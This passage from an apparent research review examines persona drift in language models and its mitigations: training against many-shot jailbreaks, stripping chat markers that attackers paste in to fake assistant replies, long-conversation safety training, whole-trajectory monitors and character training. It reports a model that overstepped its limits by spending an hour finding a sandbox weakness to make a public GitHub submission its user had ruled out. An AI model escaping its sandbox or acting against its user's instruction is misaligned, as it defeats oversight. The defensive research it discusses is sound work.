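Preventative steering protects the starting belief from bad training but does not directly address evidence in a chat. Other training methods can also protect that belief. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, or contrasting safe with unsafe answers, effectively prevented persona drift caused by training. Changing the training prompts to mention the unwanted behaviour reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. The reduction fits the earlier finding that training on insecure code does not make a model broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples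 asks for such code.

### Training a model to resist scripted examples

Further training of the kind Anil and colleagues tried against many-shot jailbreaks only delays the change of persona. To prevent it, training would have to reduce each example's weight as evidence to zero.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) obtained a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained long runs of harmful or insulting replies followed by a proper one, and others were harmless.

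They also tested input cleaning. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and an attacker can paste these markers into a message to make invented replies look genuine. An operator can strip out the markers, which forces the attacker to make up their own labels. The table shows how often another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the replies appropriate after 48 bad examples.

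| Examples | Original model | Input cleaning only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Input cleaning leaves the bad replies in the context but removes the sign that the assistant wrote them. Its success with harmful answers therefore supports the idea that text affects the persona more when it appears to come from the model. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that part of the result may instead occur because a small model doesn't understand unfamiliar labels.

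To separate the prior from the rate of updating, they plotted a measure of how unlikely the model was to give a bad reply against the number of examples, with both on logarithmic scales. The line's height roughly reflects how unlikely a bad reply is at the start, and its slope shows how quickly examples make one more likely. After training, the line was flat or rose slightly on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, it still fell, and they extrapolated that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, far more than fit in the model's context window. They think Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope because the earlier training did not include attacks with made-up labels.

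The formula predicts a flat line if γ is close to zero. But the model had not stopped learning from context in general, since it could still learn an unfamiliar number task from examples as well as before. The training seems to have reduced the weight the model gives to one kind of evidence, or changed what the model infers from it. The model may now treat a long list of bad replies as a sign that the user is attacking it, which would explain why more examples sometimes made a bad reply slightly less likely.

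This is consistent with the inference account, but also with the model having learned a rule to refuse after a list of bad replies. Neither explanation gives reason to expect the training to help in the restaurant chat, where no single reply is bad enough to be recognisable as part of an attack. When the training data contained no made-up labels, the training did not even protect against attacks that used them.

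The training also had a small drawback. In long harmless conversations, judges who compared pairs of replies preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges rated each reply separately, they rated the two models' replies equally appropriate.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to steer the model's representation of who had written the examples. The steering was either too weak to help or strong enough to disrupt ordinary learning from context.

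### Training for long conversations

Developers can also train a model on the kinds of conversation in which it has failed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies to people in distress. The company tested its models on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen as likely to cause failures, and estimated that the latest models remained more than 95% reliable. In a comparison of versions, the updated GPT-5 was safer overall and its safety held up better as conversations grew longer.

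Several changes could produce this. The model might start with a stronger bias toward the cautious Assistant, give less weight to its earlier concessions, or be better at recognising a person in danger. Only the first two concern the persona. Distinguishing them would require plotting the failure rate against conversation length before and after training, as Ackerman and Panickssery did for scripted attacks.

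OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works alone for hours or days. During internal use, it sometimes took unauthorised actions. In one case, a user told it to post its results only on Slack, but the project's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, its restricted working environment, and then made the submission.

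OpenAI paused access and investigated. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them better kept it aligned for longer. Among the training methods, this result most clearly supports the explanation that instructions fade, although the company published no figures. The GitHub incident may have been a conflict between two instructions rather than a lapse of memory. In-context inference gives no particular reason to expect better memory for instructions to help, unless a remembered instruction also counts as evidence about the speaker.

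The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause the session, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something no user would approve. A similar monitor might be useful for chats. In the restaurant example, the joke, the nickname and the half-sentence about risk would each pass a check on single replies, but someone reading the whole conversation could see where it was heading.

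### Character training

The Assistant may drift partly because developers left much of its character undefined, as nostalgebraist argues. In character training, developers specify the personality and values they want and train the model to express them. Beckmann and Butlin cite Anthropic's post-training as an example because it follows Claude's constitution, a document that describes a character and a set of values.

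According to the inference account, this should make one version of the Assistant much more probable than the rest, so a friendly chat would be less likely to turn a cautious adviser into an indulgent one. Training GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler gave it a Hitler persona that was hard to dislodge, and a good character might become equally resistant to bad evidence.

This implies that a model should drift less on the traits its developers specified than on those they left open. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on equally detailed descriptions, only one of which covers how to treat a user's risky plans, and then putting both through the same long conversations.

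*ContextEcho* tested many Claude models but cannot settle the question. Some of them drifted a great deal, so a written character does not guarantee a steady manner. But the benchmark's scale treats denying all preferences as fully assistant-like, so it would count admitting to liking Python as drift, even if the developer wants an assistant that can do so.

### The cost of a fixed persona

A model that could never leave the Assistant persona would be worse at some legitimate tasks. Novelists need convincing villains, and a trainee counsellor may want to practise with a difficult client. In the one detailed example of capping, Qwen still accepted the role of an information broker but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. However, the capability tests did not include fiction. Capping would probably harm fiction most, because requests for a particular authorial voice are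 among the messages that move models furthest from the Assistant.

Emotional conversations are harder to handle. *ContextEcho*'s anchor includes a statement that the model has no opinions about its relationship with the user. This is harmless in a coding session, but someone who has spent two hours describing a bereavement might experience the sudden change of manner as rejection and stop talking. In the case studies of capping, the models kept offering emotional support while encouraging contact with other people. That seems much better, though the researchers did not claim that these replies were ideal.

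Experts do not fully agree on what the ideal reply is. In OpenAI's study, clinicians judging whether replies about mental health were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Any method that holds a model to one way of responding also commits it to one side of those disagreements.

Earlier context sometimes makes models safer, too. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, became more careful after reading the full history of a user's delusion. A method that simply reduced the influence of earlier turns could remove this benefit along with the harm.

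The better aim is to hold some traits steady and let others change. In the restaurant chat, the Assistant could keep the jokes and the nickname, as long as it still worked out whether the user could afford the loan and asked what his wife thought. A single axis is poorly suited to this because it cannot distinguish warmth from recklessness, or an angel from a demon. Persona vectors for particular traits might work better, and so might a reminder that the user wants honest advice about money. To compare these methods, researchers would need to score warmth and caution separately, because a method that makes a model colder can easily be mistaken for one that makes it safer.
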